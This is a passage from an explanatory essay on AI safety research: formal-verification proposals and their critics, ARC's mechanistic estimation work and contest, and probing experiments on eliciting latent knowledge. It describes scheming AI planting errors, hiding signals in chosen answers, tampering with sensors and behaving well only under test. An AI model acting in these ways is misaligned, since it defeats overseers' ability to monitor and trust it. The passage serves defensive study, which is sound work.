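Ammann expects AI to help here too, by drafting parts of the model, pointing out contradictions, and showing people surprising plans that the current specification would allow. People would still audit the result, and she does not want AI to do all the modelling, because a scheming system could plant errors. Dickson thinks this help will arrive too late. Experts have already spent millions of hours on models of physics and biology, and he doubts a few orders of magnitude more expert-level workers would finish the job soon. He expects only a superintelligent system could, and by then the danger would already exist. Ammann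 replies that AI already helps programmers a great deal and that writing formal models is a similar skill. But a programmer can run a program and see it fail, while an error in a world model may stay hidden until the world behaves in a way the model did not predict.

### The main critiques and the replies

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. He accuses advocates of promising 0% failure rates for complex AI systems in the physical world, when engineers normally produce estimates. Agustín Martínez Suñe replied that this misdescribes the position paper, whose specifications can include probabilities of harm. Ammann adds that a rough model can still support a guarantee if it is *sound*, meaning that what really happens always falls within the range the model allows. The tank model doesn't have to include the exact rate of warming, only a limit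 that the rate never exceeds. To allow for things that nobody can assign a probability to, Ammann suggests using sets of probability distributions, as infra-Bayesian theory does. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is funding a modelling language of this kind as part of its Safeguarded AI programme.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the position paper began, wrote in the comments that he found it laughable to claim that such models can be feasible without being vacuous. A self-driving car illustrates his worry. If the model lets other drivers do anything, nobody can prove that the car will avoid a collision. If the model assumes that they stop at red lights, a proof is possible, but the guarantee fails when somebody doesn't stop. Advocates need a model broad enough to be true and narrow enough to prove something useful, and for systems that involve people, nobody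 has shown that one exists. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that monitoring a system after deployment would be pointless if its developers had a guarantee. This seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it still is.

The sharpest dispute is about biology. Dickson considers a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it cannot make anything harmful. He argues that to predict what a new virus would do to a person, researchers would have to simulate the virus and the whole body over a period of years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single minimal cell, which is much simpler than a human cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need to know the body's initial state, and when scientists at Google mapped one-millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In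 his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimated that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Ammann proposes proving something narrower. A virus has to get into human cells to infect anyone, so researchers could model whether any of its proteins can help it through a cell's outer membrane. That requires simulating tiny patches of membrane instead of entire bodies. The check would also block some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable in a cautious model. It would not cover another of Dickson's examples, a harmful sequence that someone inserts directly into a cell's DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Omohundro would avoid modelling the biology by having a biosafety board list the permitted sequences and proving that the machine cannot make any others. This is much easier to prove, but the board would still have to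 judge whether a sequence is harmful.

In a comment under Dickson's essay, a supporter of proof-carrying code described a similar gap in software. Programmers may be able to prove that a program does exactly what they want and resists attack, but not that it will never harm another system, for example by sending an old database server a series of ordinary-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug. Proving that would require describing every flaw in every machine the program might reach. Omohundro replied that his goal is to make infrastructure safe against attack, so engineers would prove that each server cannot be broken into rather than that each AI is harmless. They could do this one system at a time, but unverified servers would stay exposed in the meantime. Omohundro expects a dangerous transition, and another commenter noted that an AI might build its own infrastructure out of sight.

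Even with a valid proof, people may not know whether it applies to the system they are using. Dickson points out that a device could have a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect, and that a user of an online chatbot cannot see what is running. He concludes that any such guarantee would need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. Ammann would use cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware, but she accepts that people would also have to be able to trust the hardware.

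A system could also hide information in an answer that meets the specification. If 1,024 designs all pass the check, the system's choice among them can carry ten bits, enough for a short signal to another system or a small step in manipulating a person. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. One commenter asked what share of valuable work has a single provably correct answer. Another suggested limiting how many bits a person may receive from the system in total, but admitted that nobody knows a safe limit and that the time the AI takes to reply could leak more.

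How much people would give up by using the approach depends on which problems it can handle. Ammann does not recommend it for chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify. She thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and other areas that scientists already understand well. Omohundro makes the broader claim that a system that accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs can solve any problem people want solved. Hatfield-Dodds thinks such a system could not compete with a general one, which in Christiano's terms would mean a very high alignment tax. He also complained that advocates stress well-understood areas when they defend feasibility and powerful general AI when they argue for importance. Ammann's best reply is that securing power grids and software would reduce the damage a hostile system could do, even if that system had not itself been proven safe.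 This is more believable than the stronger claim that provable safety is "the only path".

### Can anyone check the world model without trial and error?

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. That may be true, but the accurate model could be inside the AI, in concepts that nobody else understands, as it was for the owners of the vault.

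Some of the evidence for a model of the world can come from existing science. Omohundro argues that physicists already have a complete account of the forces in everyday life, and that engineers have grounded their own models in it. One commenter doubted the claim about engineers, arguing that someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze could not predict how it freezes under pressure. In practice, the commenter wrote, engineers measure at the scale they care about and build in large safety margins. Another commenter disagreed about physics but probably agreed that the gap between physics and engineering models matters for verification. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that physics alone will not show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. Those facts have to come from observation.

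The approach therefore needs trial and error, but mostly on ordinary things. Engineers can measure how fast the tank warms up, or how often the pumps fail, without running a powerful AI. If they get something wrong, they can correct the world model and measure again, which may not be possible after a failed test of a dangerous system. This seems to be the approach's main advantage for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument.

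The measurements can be hard to get, though. If engineers watch n steps and the model is never wrong, they can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To support a rate of 0.0001 per step, they need about 30,000 steps without an error. To support a rate of one in a billion, they need about three billion. They must also observe the tank under the conditions that the AI will create. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, for which nobody has measurements.

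For this reason advocates plan to keep checking after deployment. Ammann describes an advanced controller that runs the system, with a simple, cautious controller as a backup. The gatekeeper only has to look a couple of steps ahead and prove that the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't prove this, it switches to the backup. A separate monitor also switches to the backup if the system does something the model doesn't allow. If these safeguards caught 99% of model errors in time, the bound for the tank would fall from 0.095 to about 0.001. But if both controllers relied on the same pump, a pump failure would defeat the backup too. Engineers would also need evidence for the 99% figure, which they could get by deliberately causing faults in a real tank.

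The monitor also depends on its sensors. Tegmark and Omohundro list trustworthy sensors among the unsolved problems, since an attacker could alter the output of a single camera. They suggest checking several sensors against each other, which Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on for the vault.

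## Estimates tested against random sampling: ARC's work since 2022

ARC did not want the vault's safety to depend on extra cameras, so it needed another way to detect tampering. Its later plan is to examine why the vault system predicts what the camera will show. On an ordinary day, the system predicts a picture of a diamond because there is a diamond in front of the camera. If the system has taken control of the camera, it makes the same prediction through a different computation. Someone who could explain the normal prediction could flag every case that the explanation does not cover. ARC calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*.

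The plan doesn't need the honest reporter that the builder never found a reliable way to train. It also doesn't require translating the system's concepts into human ones, because no person has to read the explanation. In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation is a formal object that may be as large as the network and just as hard for people to follow. An algorithm uses it to predict what the network will do. Most research on the insides of neural networks aims for partial explanations that people can understand, while ARC wants complete ones that only an algorithm has to be able to use.

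### Catastrophes too rare to sample

ARC has mostly set anomaly detection aside for now, according to its researcher Michael Winer, and has concentrated on a simpler use for explanations. Suppose developers build a *catastrophe detector* that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless, perhaps by having several existing AI systems investigate the outputs together. The developers search for the kinds of input that set it off most often, then train the model to behave better on them.

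A model smarter than the detector might fool it, though ARC still hopes anomaly detection can deal with this. Even a perfect detector would not be enough. If the model causes a catastrophe on one input in a trillion, developers would have to run it about a trillion times to see this happen once. They may not be able to check every output after deployment either, because the detector could take much longer to run than the model.

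ARC gives an example of how understanding a network could help. Suppose the detector goes off only when an output meets three independent conditions, each of which is met one time in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Waiting for the detector to go off would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but developers who knew about the three conditions could estimate each one's probability from about a million samples and multiply the results, using about three million samples in total.

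This approach reduces the sampling needed only if the developers know that the conditions are independent. If the conditions always occurred together, a catastrophe would happen one time in a million, a trillion times more often than if they were independent, but the three separate estimates would be the same. The developers therefore have to learn from the structure of the model and the detector that nothing connects the conditions.

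### Heuristic arguments and coincidences

In 2022, Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether there is a general framework for reasoning that estimates a quantity by deduction without proving the answer. ARC calls such reasoning a *heuristic argument*. Each step is an approximation that may not have a rigorous justification. The most common approximation treats two things as independent until someone points out a connection.

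Suppose a small circuit reads three random bits and outputs 1 if the first two bits are both 1 and the last two bits are both 1. Each half of this condition is true a quarter of the time, so a heuristic argument that treats the halves as independent gives a one in sixteen chance of outputting 1. The true chance is one in eight because both halves use the middle bit, and pointing this out improves the argument. A heuristic argument carries a single best guess through a network. The guess may be wrong, but it avoids a problem with verification tools, whose guaranteed ranges can grow too wide to be useful.

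ARC's hope that such guesses can always be improved rests on what it calls the *no-coincidence principle*, which says that if a heuristic argument makes something look wildly unlikely and it happens anyway, there must be a structural reason. For example, if nearby numbers are treated as independent, primes thin out slowly enough to predict infinitely many pairs that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved this, but if there were only finitely many pairs, ARC would expect to find a reason. Winer stresses that ARC does not think every heuristic argument is right, only that a better argument can account for each failure.

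The principle is a belief about mathematics that ARC has not proved. Applied to AI, it means that if a network should, by a rough estimate, set off the detector half the time but never does, something in its weights explains why.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

A *mechanistic estimate* predicts a network's behaviour from its structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble those already tried. Suppose a network reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a crude heuristic argument provides only an estimate that its average output is 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it outputs 1 every time.

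In ARC's example, a person who treats the 100 checked inputs as a random sample will estimate that the average output is 1. A mechanistic estimator gives 100 divided by 2ⁿ, where n is the number of bits in the input, because it has no structural evidence about the unchecked inputs and leaves its estimate for them at 0. With 10 bits there are 1,024 possible inputs and the estimate is about 0.1, while with 100 bits it is about 8 × 10⁻²⁹.

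This looks absurd if the network always outputs 1. ARC believes such a network has a short explanation, and that an estimator should answer 1 only after receiving it. The strictness makes more sense when the network may be deceptive, because a model that recognises tests could behave well on every tested input and badly elsewhere. Sampling would then give misleading evidence about untested inputs.

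ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Winer's working rule is never to assume that a model's unobserved behaviour resembles its observed behaviour. The rule also applies to single neurons, groups of neurons and anything researchers construct from the network. Otherwise researchers could make the same mistake about a model's parts as about the whole.

The rule still allows random choices. In Winer's example, each number below 2³⁰ counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the goal is to estimate the average. If someone checks 1,000 numbers at random and finds 520 that count as +1 and 480 that count as −1, the total is 40. The sampler divides 40 by 1,000 and estimates an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimator treats the unchecked numbers as cancelling out, so it divides 40 by 2³⁰ and gets about 0.00000004. The true average is very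 close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much better here. It would be much worse if the unchecked numbers did not cancel out, and mathematicians have not proved that the values behave independently.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC gave itself a clear target for such estimates, the *matching sampling principle* (MSP). It conjectures that for every network architecture there is an estimator, and for every setting of the network's parameters there is an explanation, that together meet four conditions:

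1. The explanation is no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of the parameters.
2. For any tolerance ε, the estimator takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
3. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output. This is the average squared error from 1/ε² random samples.
4. The estimate is mechanistic.

With a tolerance of 0.01, for example, the estimator may use about as much time as 10,000 runs of the network. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which allows a typical error of 0.005.

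These conditions have a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the network's input into a context and a remainder. The estimator has to predict the average output over all remainders for a randomly chosen context, and the explanation cannot depend on which context is chosen. With 100-bit contexts there are about 10³⁰ answers, too many for the explanation to list. The error only has to be small on average over contexts, because no single explanation could help with every context an opponent might choose.

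ARC illustrates why it believes the principle with a network whose average output is about 0.49, though a simple heuristic argument gives 0.5. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, there must be a reason for it, such as parts of the network reusing the same inputs, and the explanation can include that reason.

The difference could also come partly from chance. Suppose only the first 10 bits of the input matter, and the network happens to output 1 on 502 of the 1,024 possible combinations of those bits. That is close enough to half to need no explanation, but the estimator still needs an explanation showing that the other bits are irrelevant. With that information, it can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer with about a tenth of the work.

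With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would check half the combinations and assume that the rest split evenly. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, against 2.2 for sampling with 512 random runs. ARC aims only to match sampling in general because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can shorten. It expects an estimator that never does worse than sampling to do much better on trained networks, which have much more structure.

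Developers could use a good explanation only if they could find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there must be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a fixed multiple of the training time. It receives the same random choices as the training algorithm and builds up the explanation as the network learns. The estimates must be as good as those from sampling, averaged over both training runs and contexts.

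If explaining a network takes as long as training it, the alignment tax is 100%. ARC considers this a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe. Companies may disagree, since a competitor that skipped the explanation could train for twice as long on the same budget.

### Carrying a distribution through a network

ARC first tried the principle on small mathematical problems. One was to estimate what fraction of a sphere lies on the chosen side of each of several random planes through its centre, which is equivalent to estimating how often a single-layer network outputs all zeros. Each plane cuts the sphere in half, so treating two planes as independent gives a quarter, but the true fraction is a third if the directions they face are 60 degrees apart. ARC's algorithm takes in one plane at a time and summarises the result so far as a simple polynomial. ARC reports that the algorithm is competitive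 with sampling, and that similar methods work for random logical formulas and some properties of random matrices.

The largest result so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain neural network in which each neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. Wu and colleagues study MLPs with random weights, as before training, and random inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). For one particular network, the task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs.

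Their method never runs the network on an input. It describes the values at each layer with *cumulants*, which are summary statistics of increasing order. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, which measure how much the values spread out and how they move together. Third and higher orders are zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure how far the values depart from one. The method is called *cumulant propagation*, and it works layer by layer:

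1. Start with the inputs, which all have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and are independent of each other.
2. At each set of weights, calculate the cumulants of the weighted sums from those of the previous layer.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well where the neuron's values usually fall. Use the polynomial to estimate the cumulants of the results, up to some maximum order.
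4. Repeat until the last layer and report the averages there.

A tiny network with two inputs, x and y, shows why the higher orders matter. The first layer computes 3x + 4y and 4x + 3y and replaces negative results with 0. The second layer subtracts the second number from the first and again replaces a negative result with 0.

| What the estimate keeps track of | Average output |
|---|---|
| The average and variance of each neuron | 1.65 |
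| The covariance between neurons as well | 0.39 |
| Exact answer | 0.28 |

The two sums usually rise and fall together, so their difference is small. An estimate that treats the sums as varying separately is about six times too high. Including their covariance corrects most of the error. The rest comes from treating the difference as Gaussian, although it is exactly 0 about 45% of the time. Higher-order cumulants describe such departures from a Gaussian distribution.

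Tracking every cumulant would be impractical, because a layer with 256 neurons has millions of third-order ones. In a wide random network, most cumulants that involve several different neurons are small, while those that involve the same neuron more than once can be large. Wu and colleagues treat the large ones more carefully. When they removed this extra treatment, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider, and the method no longer matched sampling.

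### The theorem and the tests

Wu and colleagues prove their main result for networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and independent Gaussian weights. Random sampling takes time of order n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of order ε², because it needs about 1/ε² runs and each run involves about n² weights per layer. The basic version of cumulant propagation takes time of the same order, but a version that stores its tables of cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε².

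The theorem applies in the limit of large n. The tolerance must shrink no faster than some power of 1/n, and the faster version also needs ε² to be at most of order 1/n². For a network of width 256, that is roughly the accuracy of 65,000 samples or more. The error is averaged over random networks, so the estimate may be poor for some of them. The theorem also omits constant factors, which could cancel the advantage at any width used in practice.

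Wu and colleagues therefore tested real networks up to 256 neurons wide, with the activation function max(x, 0). They compared each estimate with the average of about 17 billion random runs, which they treated as the correct answer. To compare costs, they counted the arithmetic operations that each method needed. At width 256 the results depended heavily on the number of hidden layers, meaning the layers between input and output:

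| Hidden layers | Best versions of cumulant propagation compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better, and more than 100 times in places |
| 8 | Worse once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

With 4 hidden layers, the method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Sampling that spreads its inputs evenly instead of choosing them at random improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10. Counting operations instead of running time favours the new method somewhat. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise the code.

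The test closest to ARC's purpose concerned rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the last layer so that a neuron outputs 1 if its value exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of an event that may be very unlikely. Their method, cumulant propagation, used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. If an event happens once in 569,500 inputs, that many runs would give an estimate of zero about 99 times out of 100, and most of the remaining times an estimate of 1 in 5,695, which is a hundred times too high. For events about this rare, cumulant propagation had a typical error of under 30%. It outperformed every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695.

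Methods that look inside the network had done less well in ARC's earlier experiments on rare events. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tried to estimate the chance that a small trained transformer would produce a particular unlikely word. One group of methods searched for inputs that led to the word, then corrected for the bias the search introduced. Another fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated to its extremes. Both groups beat plain sampling, but the search methods did better. The 2026 result reverses this order only for untrained networks, where the theory is strongest.

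Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small random network to imitate a larger one. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They hope to train larger networks this way eventually, because ordinary training may never sample a very rare disaster, while a mechanistic estimate would include its probability from the start.

### A contest to beat sampling

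In May 2026 ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine learning competitions, invited the public to improve on these algorithms in the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. "White-box" methods use a network's weights, while black-box methods only run the network. An entry takes the weights of a random network and predicts the average output of each neuron. The organisers compare its predictions for the last layer with the averages from a very large random sample. Entries can use any method that stays within a fixed number of arithmetic operations, and ARC encourages entrants to use language models. ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

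| Round | Width | Layers | Operations allowed per network | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from 28 May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None |
| Phase 1, from 18 June | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $50,000 |
| Phase 2, until 17 October | 1,024 | 16 | about 2.2 × 10¹² | $100,000 |

In every round, the budget was enough to run the network on roughly 65,000 random inputs. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) described the extra layers as a tougher problem, and they did prove harder. In the warm-up round, the best entries seemed to be variants of ARC's third-order method combined with small learned networks. In Phase 1, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). AIcrowd had not finished re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on new networks when it opened Phase 2,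 so the final ranking may change.

*A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that one entrant measured a 46-fold gain from ARC's third-order method on networks with 4 layers but only a 1.3-fold gain with 32 layers. Another found that propagating only the first two orders gave about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. Errors from each layer persist through the calculation, so they accumulate over 32 layers. Sampling avoids this because it runs the real network and its only error comes from the choice of inputs.

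Some of the strongest published entries combined the two approaches. One team used a quick calculation to find neurons that almost always or almost never output 0, which are easy to handle, and saved its samples for the uncertain ones. Another entrant calculated the averages at layer 6 and compared them with the averages from a random sample. If the sample's values at that layer were too high, its final outputs were probably off in a related way, and correcting for this cut the error by a factor of about 2.4. The survey has a large gap, though, because the entrants at the top of the public leaderboard published nothing about their methods.

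Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where K is the maximum cumulant order, L the number of layers and n the width. This may explain why the method does so much worse on deeper networks. At a width of 256, going from 4 layers to 32 raises L/n from 1/64 to 1/8. That makes the bound for third-order cumulants 512 times looser, while sampling takes only 8 times as much computation. In Phase 2, L/n is back to 1/64, although a fixed budget may not be enough to compute cumulants of the same order at the larger width.

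AIcrowd says it made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower so that methods like cumulant propagation would be more competitive. That is reasonable for a contest meant to improve those methods, but it would make a Phase 2 win weaker evidence for the MSP than a Phase 1 win would have been. A Phase 1 loss does not refute the MSP, since a better mechanistic algorithm for deep networks may exist. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $30,000 across the two phases for ideas that improve understanding, and favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or careful tuning.

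### From random networks to trained ones

A random network cannot scheme, so ARC's results will matter for safety only if they extend to trained networks. ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The base case is estimating the behaviour of a random network, and the inductive step is updating that estimate after each small step of training. The inductive step is much harder, because training can make particular high-order connections important. Suppose a network learns to misbehave only when 20 particular bits of its input have the right values. This happens about once in a million random inputs, and no two or three of those bits are enough to reveal it. A method that tracks only low-order cumulants would very likely miss it.

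ARC proposes giving the estimator *advice*, an explanation of which connections to follow. One idea is to describe a trained network as if its weights were a random draw from a more structured distribution, so that the estimator could treat whatever that structure leaves out as random. ARC does not think this works quite as stated. In 2025, it reported substantial progress but no full solution for wide two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. Winer later wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

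Advice may also be impossible to find in a finished network. Most cryptographers believe that people can scramble a program so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, no efficient analysis of them could find it. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it enters the weights. A regulator or customer who received only the finished model could not do this.

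The regulator might not be able to check the advice either. ARC's version of the principle does not require the estimator to verify its explanation, because an explanation may have to include the claim that training picked an unusually unlucky network, and there may be no short proof of that. ARC considered a version with checkable explanations, but it would let the estimator take longer by a factor of the network's size, which could mean a trillion times longer for a network with a trillion parameters.

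Developers have to learn some facts about real inputs from data, because nobody can deduce, for example, how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. ARC accepts this because those facts have not been optimised to deceive anyone, whereas training has heavily optimised the model's parameters to look good to people. It would learn about the inputs by observation and about the model by deduction. This already helps in simple cases. If developers know that an input follows a Gaussian distribution with an unknown average, they can estimate the average from samples and calculate the rest, which gives a smaller error than running every sample through the model. ARC had spent very little time on more realistic cases when Winer wrote.

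Even if all this worked, the estimate would be only as good as the definition of a catastrophe. Winer calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. Anomaly detection would help with outputs that fool the detector, but he says that nobody has turned the idea of a good result "for the wrong reasons" into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. He cannot explain how anomaly detection would work, and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. ARC's most precise results concern how often a network produces a given output, while the problem of the thief's perfect fake in the ELK report still has no exact statement.

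### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the plan. He thought the team might still find a useful technique along the way, but he doubted that explanations could do what ARC wanted.

Matolcsi worried mainly about facts that have no explanation. A language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words occur together in its training data, and an explanation can only take this as given. But if an explanation may take some facts as given, it might also take it as given that the model always behaves well when people ask it to. A deceptive model would fit that description until it stopped behaving well. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate harmless brute facts from patterns complicated enough to hide deception.

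He also asked what would determine the contents of an explanation of limited size. It would have to leave out many irrelevant details of the network but include any scheming, even though scheming might make no difference to the model's performance in training. One defender of the plan compared this to training, in which a network comes to memorise some facts and derive others from general rules without anyone specifying which. The defender suggested that a similar process might find the right explanation. Matolcsi replied that training can succeed at prediction without getting rid of scheming, so a similar process might not expose scheming either.

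ARC's researchers conceded some points at first. One agreed that every realistic application to alignment would face the problem of brute facts, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data. The same researcher worried that anomaly detection might raise false alarms and that errors might swamp estimates of very small probabilities. If the true chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion and the estimator's errors add up to one in a million, the estimate gives very little information about the true chance.

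ARC once expected to have to accept even some logical facts, such as the value of a queen in chess, without explanation. By 2026 it held that everything about a purely computational system has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside world need to come from observation. On this view, an estimator should be able to work out how much a chess program's chance of winning falls when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games. Wu and colleagues say their own conjecture, which they call bold, would similarly let someone estimate how often one chess network beats another without any games between them.

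This changes the answer to Matolcsi's question about choosing what to explain. ARC now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps with typical questions about it, rather than an explanation fitted to a particular behaviour. The explanation would leave out details without structure, and the estimator would handle those by running longer on each question. ARC would prefer the simplest brute facts about the data that account for the model's performance. For example, it is a simple fact that "Obama" follows "Barack", but the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should never be accepted as a brute fact.

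The reply makes the plan easier to test, because ARC can no longer set aside a failure to explain a purely computational network as a brute fact. It also makes the plan more ambitious, as ARC admits, because the plan now depends on explaining all the structure in a trained network. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

ARC agreed with another of his objections. If the vault's AI system builds a second AI system to guard the diamond, or hires people to do it, an explanation of the first system may not reveal whether the new guards are honest. ARC replied that an aligned system is not guaranteed to align the systems it builds. ARC can only offer such a system the same help it hopes to give human researchers, a better method for aligning the systems they build.

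## Experiments on language models that bear on eliciting latent knowledge

ARC's numerical tests mostly use networks with random weights, and its earlier work on trained transformers concerned the probabilities of unlikely words. Other researchers have tried to answer the question that Christiano and colleagues asked about the vault for ordinary trained language models. They need a model that knows something and does not report it, so they usually train one to behave that way, then check whether some method can recover what the model knows.

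### Searching for truth without labels

An influential early method is *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. A language model turns whatever it reads into long lists of numbers called *activations*. Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that tracks whether a statement is true, without giving the search any examples of true statements. They relied on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right:

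1. Write a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the activations for each version.
2. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the two words themselves matter less.
3. Train a *probe*, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability that the statement is true, to minimise this loss:

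loss = (p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05, one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, and one that gives 1 and 0 has a loss of 0.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. On the five models that had not already trained on most of the data, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on the correct answers. CCS separates statements into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true, so the researchers scored it both ways and kept the better result. When they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. But the wrong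 answers didn't mislead most of the models, and the researchers suspected that the one whose accuracy fell was reacting to an unfamiliar prompt. They didn't test CCS on a model that was lying.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that a probe can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) without tracking truth. For any feature that splits the questions into two groups, a probe that gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" in one group, and the reverse in the other, has a loss of exactly zero. This proves only that such probes exist, so the researchers also tested whether training would find them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones, which had been good, fell to chance, and many CCS probes sorted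 the prompts perfectly by the added word.

Next they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, also chosen at random, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, Alice never gave an opinion on the question being asked, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer about companies and did well on everything else. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points.

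Alice's opinion is consistent in the same way as the truth, since she cannot think a review is both positive and negative. A probe that reports her opinion is a crude, small-scale version of the human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect cleverer consistency tests to have the same weakness, because representing what many different people believe is useful to a powerful model, though they call this speculation. They also note that their probe might only be checking whether the word "positive" appears twice. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) states the assumption behind CCS more exactly. After step 2 removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining feature must be the knowledge that researchers want.

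### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models (trained them a little further) separately on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 models. Each was trained to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, the mistake is to accept a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 45 = 78.

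The researchers trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe for either would fit the training data. The two answers differ only in Bob's prompts. The same kind of ambiguity made the baseline in the ELK report fail, but here the probes mostly tracked the correct answer, especially those on the network's middle layers.

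Mallen and colleagues measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average, and one that had learned Alice's scored 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap between these scores, for a score a little under 0.8. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. CCS recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained without labels on everyone's questions, the use its inventors intended.

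A simple form of anomaly detection also flagged Bob's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95 after seeing only Alice's easy ones. This gives limited support to ARC's plan, because every untruthful example also contained a different name, and a detector that responded only to the name would have done just as well. The probing result is limited too, because the fine-tuning changed the models as little as possible, so their earlier knowledge probably survived almost intact. A model that had always learned to give people the answers they expect might store its knowledge differently.

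### Harder datasets

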